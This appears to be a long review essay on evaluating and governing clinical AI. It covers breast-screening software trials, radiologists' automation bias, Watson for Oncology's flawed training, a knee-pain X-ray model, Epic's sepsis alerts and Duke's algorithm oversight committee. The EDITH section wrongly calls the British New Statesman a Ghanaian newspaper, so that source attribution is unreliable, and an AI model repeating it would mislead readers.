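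To sort examinations in the software group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each one for cancer risk from 1 to 10 (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026, *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*).

- With a score of 1 to 9, one radiologist read the mammogram.
- With a score of 10, two different radiologists read it.

The program could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists had to read each mammogram first without the marks and then with them. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without software, and the second could see the first one's opinion.

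This arrangement saves most of the second readings. In the Norwegian data, the same version of Transpara gave 10.1% of examinations a score of 10. At that rate, 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, a 45% reduction, close to the 44% measured in the trial.

Lång's team built safety checks into the trial's design, so the radiologists were evidently not relying on their own ability to notice if something went wrong. Before the trial began, the team set a minimum cancer detection rate and planned an early analysis to see whether the software group had fallen below it. The team also planned to count interval cancers, which takes years longer than counting the cancers found at screening.

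Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, brings together the three planned analyses:

| Analysis | Software group, per 1,000 women | Double reading, per 1,000 women | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim: cancers found at screening | 6.1 | 5.1 | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.5) |
| Full trial: cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
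| Full trial: interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |

The interim analysis of the first 80,033 women was done to check that cancer detection was no lower in the software group, and it met that criterion. The higher rate of 6.1 was not statistically significant (P = 0.052), so at that stage the trial had not shown that the software found more cancers.

The trial did raise a worry about overdiagnosis. Screening found 41 more cancers in the software group (244 against 203), and 22 of the 41 were in situ, meaning that the abnormal cells had not spread beyond where they started. Some in situ cancers would never cause harm.

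In the analysis of all 105,934 women, screening found 29% more cancers in the software group, a difference now very unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.0021). Recalled women in that group were also more likely to have cancer than those in the other group. Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues (2026), in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, report that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which they take as a sign of real benefit. This eases concern about in situ cancers, but it can't rule out overdiagnosis, since some small invasive cancers also grow slowly.

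The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower in the software group, but the data fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial did not show that the software prevents them. The trial was designed to test non-inferiority, and it showed that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a margin agreed in advance.

In the same analysis, sensitivity was higher in the software group than with double reading (80.5% against 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both. The software group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but these counts are descriptive and not a reliable basis for conclusions. None of the three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer.

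### Britain's own trial

Italy has acted on this evidence. Bertolaccini and colleagues report that its national guidelines now suggest using software to assign each mammogram to one reader or two, as MASAI did. Britain has chosen to run its own trial, called EDITH.

*UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper the New Statesman, reports that recruitment began in Cambridge in November 2026, at the first of 30 planned sites. The trial, EDITH, will enrol nearly 700,000 women aged 50 to 71 to test whether software can replace one of the two readers. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) gives the enrolment period as three years. The universities of Cambridge and Warwick lead the trial, according to 张 (2026) in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Warwick's researchers wrote the 2021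 review, and Fiona Gilbert of Cambridge, one of EDITH's leaders, led the 2008 trial of the early software.

At least one radiologist will read every mammogram in the trial. Outside the trial, two people still read each mammogram, and the NHS will change this only if the evidence shows that the software is as safe and effective as current practice. The committee asked for something close to this in 2021.

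SelectScience's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* describes GEMINI, a prospective British study that has since filled several of the gaps the committee identified. IT Brief UK's *AI tool boosts NHS breast cancer screening accuracy* (2026) reports that an experimental Google system detected 25% of the interval cancers that routine NHS screening had missed.

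About 2.1 million British women have screening each year. If the Swedish gain of 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women carried over, screening with the software would find nearly 3,000 more cancers annually. That is a crude upper estimate of the loss from waiting, because British women are screened every three years, the British programme differs from the Swedish one in other ways, and some of the extra cancers would be overdiagnosed. But it is large enough that a committee should be able to justify each year of delay.

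The 2021 decision is easy to defend because no prospective results existed then. A second large trial is only slightly harder to justify now, because replacing one of two readers with software differs from using software to choose how many readers a mammogram gets. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes EDITH but warns that the software will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

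### Can the radiologist catch the mistakes?

Each of these arrangements keeps a radiologist at the end of the process. The usual reassurance is that she can overrule the software when it is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

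| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped radiologists a good deal when the suggested grade was wrong, but even the most experienced graded fewer than half of those mammograms correctly. It made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a clinic would mean unnecessary tests.

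These figures probably exaggerate the danger in daily practice. A good product would make far fewer than 12 errors in 40. The experiment also counted a grade as wrong even if it was only one step away on the scale, and no patient depended on the answers. But a radiologist who sees a serious software error once in several hundred mammograms may be less alert to it than one who sees an error every few minutes.

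Later research is not much more reassuring. Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply in experiments where the software gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer, and that doctors trained to use AI still followed its mistaken advice. In one colonoscopy study, doctors working without software found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they began using it routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez considers all of this evidence weak because it comes from single studies or designs with obvious flaws. The colonoscopy study, for example, compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them.

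Radiologists can also make the opposite mistake and reject advice that was right. Among Norwegian women who developed interval cancers, Transpara had given its top score to 45% of the preceding mammograms. Two radiologists had passed nearly all of the women with these scores as clear or dismissed the suspicion. Yet in MASAI, where a top score brought a second reader, interval cancers fell by only about 12%, if they fell at all. The Norwegian and MASAI figures are not strictly comparable, but radiologists probably dismiss some of the cancers that the software correctly flags. Their difficulty is understandable, since screening found cancer in only about one in 19 of the Norwegian mammograms with a top score.

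The average effect of combining doctors and software is therefore hard to predict. *Association of Clinician Diagnostic Performance With Machine Learning–Based Decision Support Systems* (Vasey, Ursprung and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 37 studies of doctors reading with and without machine learning, many of them about breast cancer. Of 107 results tested for statistical significance, 54 showed an improvement, four a decline and 49 no clear change. In the six studies that resembled real practice, 16 of 20 results showed no difference. Most of the studies were small, with a median of four doctors, and in the median test set 44% of cases had the target disease.

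Less experienced doctors gained more often than senior ones. This fits the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, because less experienced doctors have the most to gain from advice but are also the least able to recognise when it is wrong.

Vasey and colleagues also found that software helped more often when doctors formed their own opinion before seeing its answer. MASAI used that order, so a hospital that switches on the marks from the start, perhaps because it is quicker, is using an arrangement the trial did not test.

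### What one reader cannot see

MASAI is much stronger evidence than any laboratory experiment, and it shows that radiologists and software can work well together. However, it tested the whole screening arrangement, much of which the radiologist doesn't control. She doesn't choose the score that triggers a second reading, or when the software's marks appear. If the software wrongly gives a cancer a low score, she is the only person who reads that mammogram.

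An individual radiologist is also badly placed to notice that the arrangement is failing. The US regulator has come to accept that this is true of readers and software errors in general. Among 5,000 women, MASAI's two methods would find about 32 and 25 cancers. A programme could lose a fifth of its detected cancers and the radiologists might blame an unlucky year. The interval cancers, about eight or nine among those 5,000 women, appear months later and often in someone else's clinic. Only someone who collects many readers' results and knows what rate to expect can see the change.

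A software update can cause such a change without anyone intending it. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and version 2.1 has been available since December 2024. Larsen and colleagues ran both on the same Norwegian mammograms:

| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all examinations scored 10 | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Share of cancers found at screening that scored 10 | 87.1% | 93.5% |
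| Share of interval cancers that scored 10 | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Share of false alarms from double reading that scored 10 | 25.2% | 31.4% |

The new version is better on the whole. Under MASAI's rule, 48 of the 737 cancers found at screening would have had a single reader, down from 95 with the old version. But the new version lowered the scores of 11 of the 737 cancers from 10, and in three of those 11 both radiologists had thought the mammogram clearly suspicious. It also gives a top score to more of the women whom radiologists recalled unnecessarily, so recalls might rise. A radiologist using the new version would still see a 10 on the screen, with no sign that its meaning had changed slightly.

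After an update, someone has to decide whether the trial's results still apply and whether the threshold should change. This requires a statistician to measure the shift and a breast specialist to judge whether the cancers that gained a second reader matter more than those that lost one. The decision has to be made before the update goes live, so it can't be left to the radiologists who read mammograms afterwards, however skilled they are.

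Professional guidance only partly reflects this. The European Society of Breast Imaging considers the software an optional aid but calls monitoring after its introduction mandatory, including of recall, biopsy and cancer detection rates (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025, in *ESR Essentials*). It also says radiologists may accept or overrule the software's findings without explaining why in their reports. This protects their independence and saves time, but it leaves hospitals with no written reasons for the disagreements, which are the cases their reviewers would most want to examine.

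## Where expert guidance misled: Watson for Oncology and knee X-rays

In breast screening, the worry is that radiologists will accept the software's mistakes. Experts can also pass their own mistakes to the software, and colleagues with the same training may not notice them. This happened in different ways with Watson for Oncology, which advised on cancer treatment, and with the scale radiologists use to grade knee X-rays.

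### One hospital's advice, sold worldwide

Watson for Oncology suggested treatments to doctors whose patients had already been diagnosed with cancer, so it was not a diagnostic tool. It is relevant here because few medical programs have depended so heavily on domain experts.

In 2012, IBM agreed to have doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, train Watson for Oncology. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT published in Scientific American, describes a training session on bladder cancer. Three oncologists, who specialised in surgery, radiation and drugs, worked through a range of clinical situations with five IBM engineers. For each situation, the oncologists had to mark treatments as green (recommended), orange (an alternative) or red (not recommended). There was little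 evidence on how to treat patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, but the oncologists still had to choose colours.

The software also searched medical journals and displayed relevant articles beside its advice. But the advice came from its training, which did not use data on which patients had lived longer. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called the result "a very unapologetic bias" and said that his hospital's vast experience was the next best thing to randomised trials. That position is reasonable for rare cancers, where a doctor who sees a few cases in a career might want to know what a specialist would do. But some users didn't know that the advice reflected one hospital's judgement. A doctor at a Florida hospital told patients that it was like a worldwide consultation.

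### What IBM's own reviewer recorded

In 2017 Andrew Norden, an oncologist and then deputy chief health officer of IBM's health division, gave two internal presentations about problems with Watson for Oncology. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) is based on portions of his slides, which record that IBM's specialists and customers had found unsafe and incorrect recommendations.

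Norden attributed much of this to the training. One or two doctors had supplied the recommendations for each type of cancer. The patients in the training cases were "synthetic", invented by the hospital's doctors. By July 2017 the training set had 635 cases for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many were needed. The resulting advice sometimes departed from the US national treatment guidelines.

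In one example, the software recommended chemotherapy plus the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries the strongest US safety warning because it can cause fatal bleeding, and doctors should not give it to patients who are already bleeding seriously. A pharmacist would probably have spotted the error at once.

Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the bleeding man was a test case, not a real patient, and STAT found no mention in the documents of harm to anyone. The hospital also defended the invented cases, saying that it had used real records in 2014 but that old records show old treatments, and standards of care were changing quickly. This is a fair point, but doctors who invent patients will tend to invent the ones they think of, and can easily leave out an awkward combination such as lung cancer with severe bleeding. IBM's publicity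 was harder to defend, because its website still referred in February 2017 to "thousands of historical cases".

IBM told STAT that it had released 11 updates in the past year and had added national guidelines for several cancers. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, notes that IBM disputed parts of the reporting, and treats the case as an illustration rather than an established account of cause and effect. This caution is sensible because the public has seen only parts of the slides.

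### Agreement in other countries

IBM and its customers mostly tested the product by measuring how often its advice for a hospital's patients matched the choice of the hospital's own doctors. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a 2026 review, covers 26 such evaluations from China, South Korea, Thailand, India and the United States. Agreement ranged from 23.2% to 95.8% and was generally lower for advanced disease, for older patients and in places where the recommended treatments were hard to get.

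Watson agreed with doctors less often on some cancers than its averages suggest. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91% agreement on 250 patients at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, but only 72% for stage II rectal cancer. The rate also depends on what counts as a match. In *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients. They counted a match if the doctors' choice was among the treatments Watson either recommended or listed "for consideration", so a program that lists many alternatives will do well on that measure.

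An agreement rate is hard to interpret. If software and doctors disagree about two patients in three, the software may be wrong, the doctors may be wrong, or both may be following reasonable but different habits. If they agree 96% of the time, the software matches ordinary practice, but the rate doesn't show whether it improves care. The bleeding man's case would count as one disagreement, the same as a harmless difference in preference. Norden wrote in his slides that the design of these studies made negative findings unlikely.

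Few of the studies measuring agreement were independent. A 2017 STAT investigation found that all but one came from a paying customer or had IBM staff as co-authors. IBM employees also co-wrote a later Thai study, *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021). Still, the crude test was useful at least once, when a Danish hospital found agreement of about 33% and decided not to buy.

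By 2018 IBM counted 230 hospitals using Watson for Oncology. In January 2022 it agreed to sell its health division's data and products to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. AuntMinnie's *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* reports that the sale included imaging software and research databases but not IBM's core Watson technology. Becker's Hospital Review's *Francisco Partners completes acquisition of IBM Watson Health's data assets* reports that the sale was complete by the end of June and the business became a company called Merative. Neither article lists Watson for Oncology among the products sold. It seems to have faded out as IBM left the business, without a regulator or an expert panel stopping it.

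### What was missing

One premise of the argument for expert panels is that experts must be involved early and have real authority. Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors were involved in Watson for Oncology from the start and decided what it would recommend, which is far more influence than clinicians usually get.

The cancer specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering had authority over the content, but nobody independent had authority over the product. IBM said that specialists at the hospital had validated the software before its release, so the same hospital wrote the answers and checked them. Oncologists from the countries where IBM was selling the software could have objected that a recommended drug was unavailable or that local guidelines differed, and a statistician could have objected to the 106 cases. Neither the United States nor South Korea required a clinical trial before hospitals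 could use the product.

Norden did review the product critically and propose sensible remedies. IBM could train it on more cases, with a statistician helping to set the minimum number, or it could start from standard guidelines, adapt them to each country and label Memorial Sloan Kettering's own preferences as such. STAT could not establish whether IBM did any of this. But Norden also warned in his slides that a rigorous study at that stage could embarrass the company or seriously damage its business, and an employee is in a poor position to stop a product the company is already selling.

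Another explanation, which Tzortzatou Nanopoulou presents as a hypothesis, is that the people running such systems did not understand them well enough to judge them. The Florida doctor's belief in a worldwide consultation fits this, but better training for buyers would have been of limited help as long as the seller's own description was misleading.

### Knee pain and the X-ray scale

In the knee X-ray case, the experts did their work properly and there was no commercial pressure. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites it as an example of using machine learning to correct an inequality. The study, published by Pierson and colleagues in 2021, examined osteoarthritis, in which the joint gradually deteriorates.

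Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis on X-rays from 0 to 4, using the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from 1957 and was developed in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Causes outside the knee, such as stress, may make the pain worse, or the scale may miss something in the knee that hurts. Which explanation is right matters because a surgeon can treat a damaged joint, but a patient whose X-ray looks mild is more likely to be offered painkillers.

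To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers trained a model to predict from the X-ray alone how much pain each patient reported. If the model accounted for more of the gap in pain between Black and other patients than the radiologists' grade did, the X-rays would have to contain signs of pain that the grade leaves out.

The data came from 4,172 people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, recruited at five American sites. Each person filled in a questionnaire that gave each knee a pain score from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. The team trained the model on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 from the other 1,295, of whom 16% were Black.

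| Gap in pain score between | Black and other patients | Lower and higher income | Without and with a college degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any adjustment | 10.6 points | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Among patients with the same radiologist's grade | 9.7 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Among patients with the same model score | 6.1 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Share of the gap explained by the grade | 9% | 16% | 8% |
| Share of the gap explained by the model | 43% | 32% | 30% |

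The share of the racial gap explained was 3% to 16% for the grade and 33% to 56% for the model (95% confidence intervals). Closer reading by experts would not have made up the difference. About a fifth of the observations had an MRI scan that radiologists had scored in detail, and in that group the MRI scores explained 2% of the racial gap, compared with 52% for the model.

The model might have predicted pain by detecting a patient's race or weight, a shortcut like those the COVID-19 detectors used, so the team checked for this. The model's score still predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income and education, and it did better than the grade within each of those groups. When they trained the model on four sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site, it explained 31% of the racial gap in pain on average, compared with 7% for the grade.

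The mix of patients mattered too. A model trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, while models trained on equally large but diverse sets explained 4.9 times as much on average. Learning from pain helped even without Black patients, but most of the improvement depended on having a diverse training set.

Experts' grades were still useful. While learning to predict pain, the network also had to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features they had scored, which guided it towards medically meaningful parts of the image. But making the grade the final answer would have been a mistake. When the team trained the same kind of network to predict only the grade, it did as well as published models built for that purpose. Despite its excellent score, that model would have had the same blind spot as the scale.

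The model explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and more than half of the racial gap remained. The researchers could not identify which features of the knee the model was using, and they called for tests on independent groups of patients. In a simulation, they found that using the model's score to define severe disease would raise the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%, but no surgeon acted on the score.

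### A hospital that tested five tools

The labels used to train a model can also leave out much of what experts do. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in 2019 observing the radiology department of a large American hospital, which they call Urbanside, as it considered five tools. They followed 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists, through 31 evaluation meetings. All five tools had impressive published scores but disappointed when the hospital tried them on its own patients.

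| Tool | Developers' labels came from | Hospital's pilot labels came from | Hospital's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | One of four experts, approved by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist | Explore further |
| Bone age from hand X-rays | Three children's radiologists, averaged | Two children's radiologists, averaged | Explore further |
| Chest X-ray triage | Four radiologists | Two chest radiologists in agreement | Explore further |
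| Mammogram reading | Biopsies | Mostly one radiologist | Unclear |
| Breast ultrasound | Biopsies or a year's follow-up | Mostly one radiologist | Unclear |

The managers first checked who had made the labels and were reassured by the experts' years of experience. After the pilots, they asked how the experts had made the labels. The ultrasound tool worked from two cropped images, without the clinical facts a radiologist would consider. For the mammogram tool, the developers had asked radiologists to read each image without the patient's earlier ones, so that people and software would have the same information. Radiologists regard skipping earlier images as malpractice. Lebovitz and colleagues describe these readings as the source of the labels, but their table lists biopsies, so the readings may instead have produced the human score that the tool appeared to beat.

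The managers then began to doubt their own labels. When they projected their reference outline of a brain tumour on a screen, they argued about its quality and described very different ways of drawing it. One said the outline met the standard protocol, but that perhaps the protocol wasn't good.

Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that labels record experts' answers but omit the practical methods experts use to reach them, such as comparing scans over time. The evidence is good, but it comes from one hospital, and the paper gives no accuracy figures for the pilots. The two breast tools also complicate the conclusion. Their developers had used biopsies, but the hospital judged the tools mainly against one radiologist's opinion, a weaker standard, so some of the tools' apparent errors may have been the radiologist's.

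The hospital went ahead with the chest tool because it only changed the order in which radiologists read the X-rays, so they would still read every one. The hospital continued with the brain and bone tools because its existing methods were poor enough that an imperfect tool might improve them. In a later article for managers, *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) advise buyers to look beyond a tool's performance reports and find out what its labels are.

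### The objection to panels, and the replies

These cases support a serious objection to expert panels. Panel members often come from one profession and sometimes from one hospital, so their habits can become the standard for everyone who uses the tool, as Memorial Sloan Kettering's did. If the whole profession shares a mistake, a panel may approve tools that repeat it and reject one that doesn't. When Pierson's team converted their model's scores to the radiologists' five-point scale, the model and the radiologists agreed on only 49% of knees. A panel that used the radiologists' grade as its reference standard would have concluded that the model was wrong about half the time, even though it predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did.

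*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) describes disagreement even among highly experienced clinicians. Such disagreement at least gives some warning of possible error, which is missing when experts all make the same mistake. The discussions in which retina specialists settled their differences over eye photographs would not reveal a shared mistake.

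One response is to vary the panel's membership. This would have helped a good deal with Watson, where doctors from Denmark or India could have said which advice didn't fit their patients. Adding radiologists from other countries would have helped less with the knee X-rays if they used the same grading scale. Patients, or clinicians who treat pain, would have been more likely to ask why people with mild grades were in so much pain. The knee researchers worked in computer science, economics, business and public health. A varied panel would still need specialists in the disease, because without them it would miss things like the warning on bevacizumab.

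Another reply is to judge tools by patient outcomes. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction*, a position paper, traces the term "ground truth" to remote sensing, where it meant measurements made on the ground rather than interpretations of data collected from a distance. By that definition, a radiologist's opinion of an X-ray is not ground truth, though a biopsy comes closer. But outcomes can mislead too. A commercial program passed over sick Black patients because it used medical cost, which is also a recorded outcome, as a measure of need. Outcomes are especially hard to use for judging treatment advice, because doctors tend to choose gentler treatments for frailer patients, who may then do worse for other reasons. Outcomes also take time to appear, and one manager at Urbanside pointed out that it takes at least a year to discover that a mammogram was wrongly reported as clear.

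Testing a tool at another hospital is the easiest response to put into practice, and it exposes local habits well. The Danish hospital needed only its own patients and doctors to see that Watson's advice did not suit them. Such testing is much worse at catching a mistake that hospitals share, because a second hospital that grades knees on the same scale will confirm the first one's results. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that models consistently missed disease more often in under-served patients across three large X-ray collections and a fourth that combined several sources. But if the labels came from radiologists' reports, as is usual, any disease the radiologists had also missed in those patients would not have counted as an error.

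## Hospital review committees: sepsis alerts and Duke Health

Local testing protects patients, but many hospitals skip it when a tool comes with software they already use. Sepsis alerts are a well-documented example. Sepsis is a dangerous response to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Its early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes in hospital patients, so doctors find it hard to recognise in time. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths.

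In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Because it came as part of the record system, a hospital could turn it on without the scrutiny that a separate purchase might bring.

### The test at Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers compared the model's scores with what had happened to 27,697 adults. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Counting a score of 6 or more as an alert gives these results:

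| Hospital stays | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| Without sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 33% and its specificity 83%. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, compared with about 15 patients picked at random. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026).

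Doctors had already given antibiotics in time to all but 183 of the 843 patients the model correctly flagged. Staff would have had to respond to alerts on about 38 patients to reach one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study, arguing that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model, which already missed 67% of cases, would miss even more. Changing the threshold would not change the model's AUC of 0.63.

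The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers imprecise. Hospitals assign those codes to get paid, and the codes are a poor guide to the hour a patient became ill, which an early warning has to come before.

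Epic's model also used a questionable input, whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list this among the likely reasons for the model's poor results elsewhere. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the order, like the chest drain on an X-ray, marks a patient who is already being treated. A clinician reading the list of inputs might well have objected. But measuring the damage required only stored records and a statistician, and any large hospital could have done it before turning the alerts on.

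### Later studies and a second version

The Michigan result was fairly typical. The 2026 meta-analysis pooled three studies with 922,754 patients or stays and got an AUC of 0.65. Nearly all the variation among the hospitals reflected real differences rather than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside results ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

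Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model and a clinical definition of sepsis, and Epic can train it on each hospital's own records. Wong, who had also led the 2021 study, and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it to their own past patients. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the cases they counted as sepsis.

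| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits with sepsis, among those counted | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the first at every site. On the same visits, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%.

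The thresholds differ so much that no hospital could safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. The Adelaide hip-fracture model had the same problem when it was applied at Stanford, and there too the problem was hard to detect from the AUC.

The last row of the table matters as much. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour until the laboratory has returned a blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model gave a usable early warning for about 42% of all cases rather than 60%. How quickly a blood count comes back depends on the emergency department's staffing and laboratory, which its nurses would know about.

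Most of the alerts are still false. To catch one case of sepsis that would develop within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces their number but does not make them more accurate.

Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new version saves lives. They also counted patients as having sepsis only if they eventually got cultures and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody recognised do not appear as missed cases. As of August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study.

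### Sepsis Watch

Duke Health, the hospital system of Duke University in North Carolina, worked with its clinicians to build its own alert, Sepsis Watch. Wong and colleagues note that Sepsis Watch's reported accuracy is generally higher than that of the second version of Epic's alert. The comparison is loose because the studies used different patients.

It is also unclear how much the clinicians' involvement explains any advantage. Epic's model improved a good deal after the company changed the definition of sepsis, the inputs and the type of model, and began training it on local records. A system built from Duke's own records would benefit from local data whether or not clinicians helped design it.

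The evidence that Sepsis Watch helps patients is weak. Some evidence supports its accuracy, including a 2025 test at several sites, but no published trial seems to show that it gets patients treated sooner or prevents deaths. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *DIHI Impact Report* (2026), it has long operated in Duke's hospitals, which suggests that staff tolerate it. But long use is poor evidence of benefit, as radiologists' years of using the first breast-screening software showed.

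Duke has published some figures for a newer model that warns of general deterioration in adult patients. The model has sent 4,517 notifications about 1,815 patients at Duke University Hospital since June 2025, or roughly 12 a day. That is probably manageable for a large hospital, but the count does not show how many warnings were right or whether anyone acted on them.

Researchers can test how alerts affect treatment. Wong and colleagues cite a 2022 randomised study of whether sepsis alerts to emergency doctors and pharmacists led to earlier antibiotics. Such a study is harder to run in hospitals that already rely on an alert, because they would have to turn the alert off for some patients.

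### Duke's oversight committee

Duke began formally reviewing algorithms after their number surged in 2017 and 2018. Michael Pencina, Duke Health's chief data scientist, calls that period one of "relative chaos" in Smith (2025), *Duke Health's AI Prescription*. In response, Duke formed Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight, a committee that reviews the models Duke uses in patient care, including those it buys.

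Pencina chairs the committee with Eric Poon, a physician who is Duke's chief health information officer. Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists 14 people, of whom five are physicians, two are nurses and one has a pharmacy degree. The others include a biostatistician, a lawyer and a specialist in regulation. Three subcommittees do the detailed work:

| Subcommittee | Who leads it |
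|---|---|
| Regulatory | A regulatory affairs director, a lawyer and the head of the office that reviews the ethics of research |
| Evaluation | A biostatistician and a physician who directs data science for women's health |
| Implementation and Monitoring | Two physicians with posts in medical informatics |

This is a much broader group than the three retina specialists who settled Google's eye labels, or the cancer specialists who trained Watson, but nobody on the list represents patients. One member, Suresh Balu, also directs the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which develops many of the tools Duke uses. His knowledge of how the tools work is useful, but he has an interest in their approval. Memorial Sloan Kettering had a similar conflict on a larger scale when it wrote Watson's advice and then validated it.

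Duke Health's process starts with a registry of its algorithms, which Pencina told Smith is the basis for everything else. He also wants hospitals to sort tools by risk and to name a clinical owner for each one. Without a named owner, nobody in particular is responsible for an alert that comes with the record system.

### One model through the four phases

*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) describes the committee's four phases: model development, silent evaluation, effectiveness evaluation and general deployment. Suppose a hospital with Duke's system had put Epic's sepsis model through these phases and got the same results that Michigan and the other sites later found.

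During model development, the team tests a model on past patients. The first version would probably have failed at this stage, because the Michigan researchers found from stored records alone that it missed two-thirds of cases. Such a test puts no patient at risk. The second version would have passed, with a threshold chosen from the hospital's own data.

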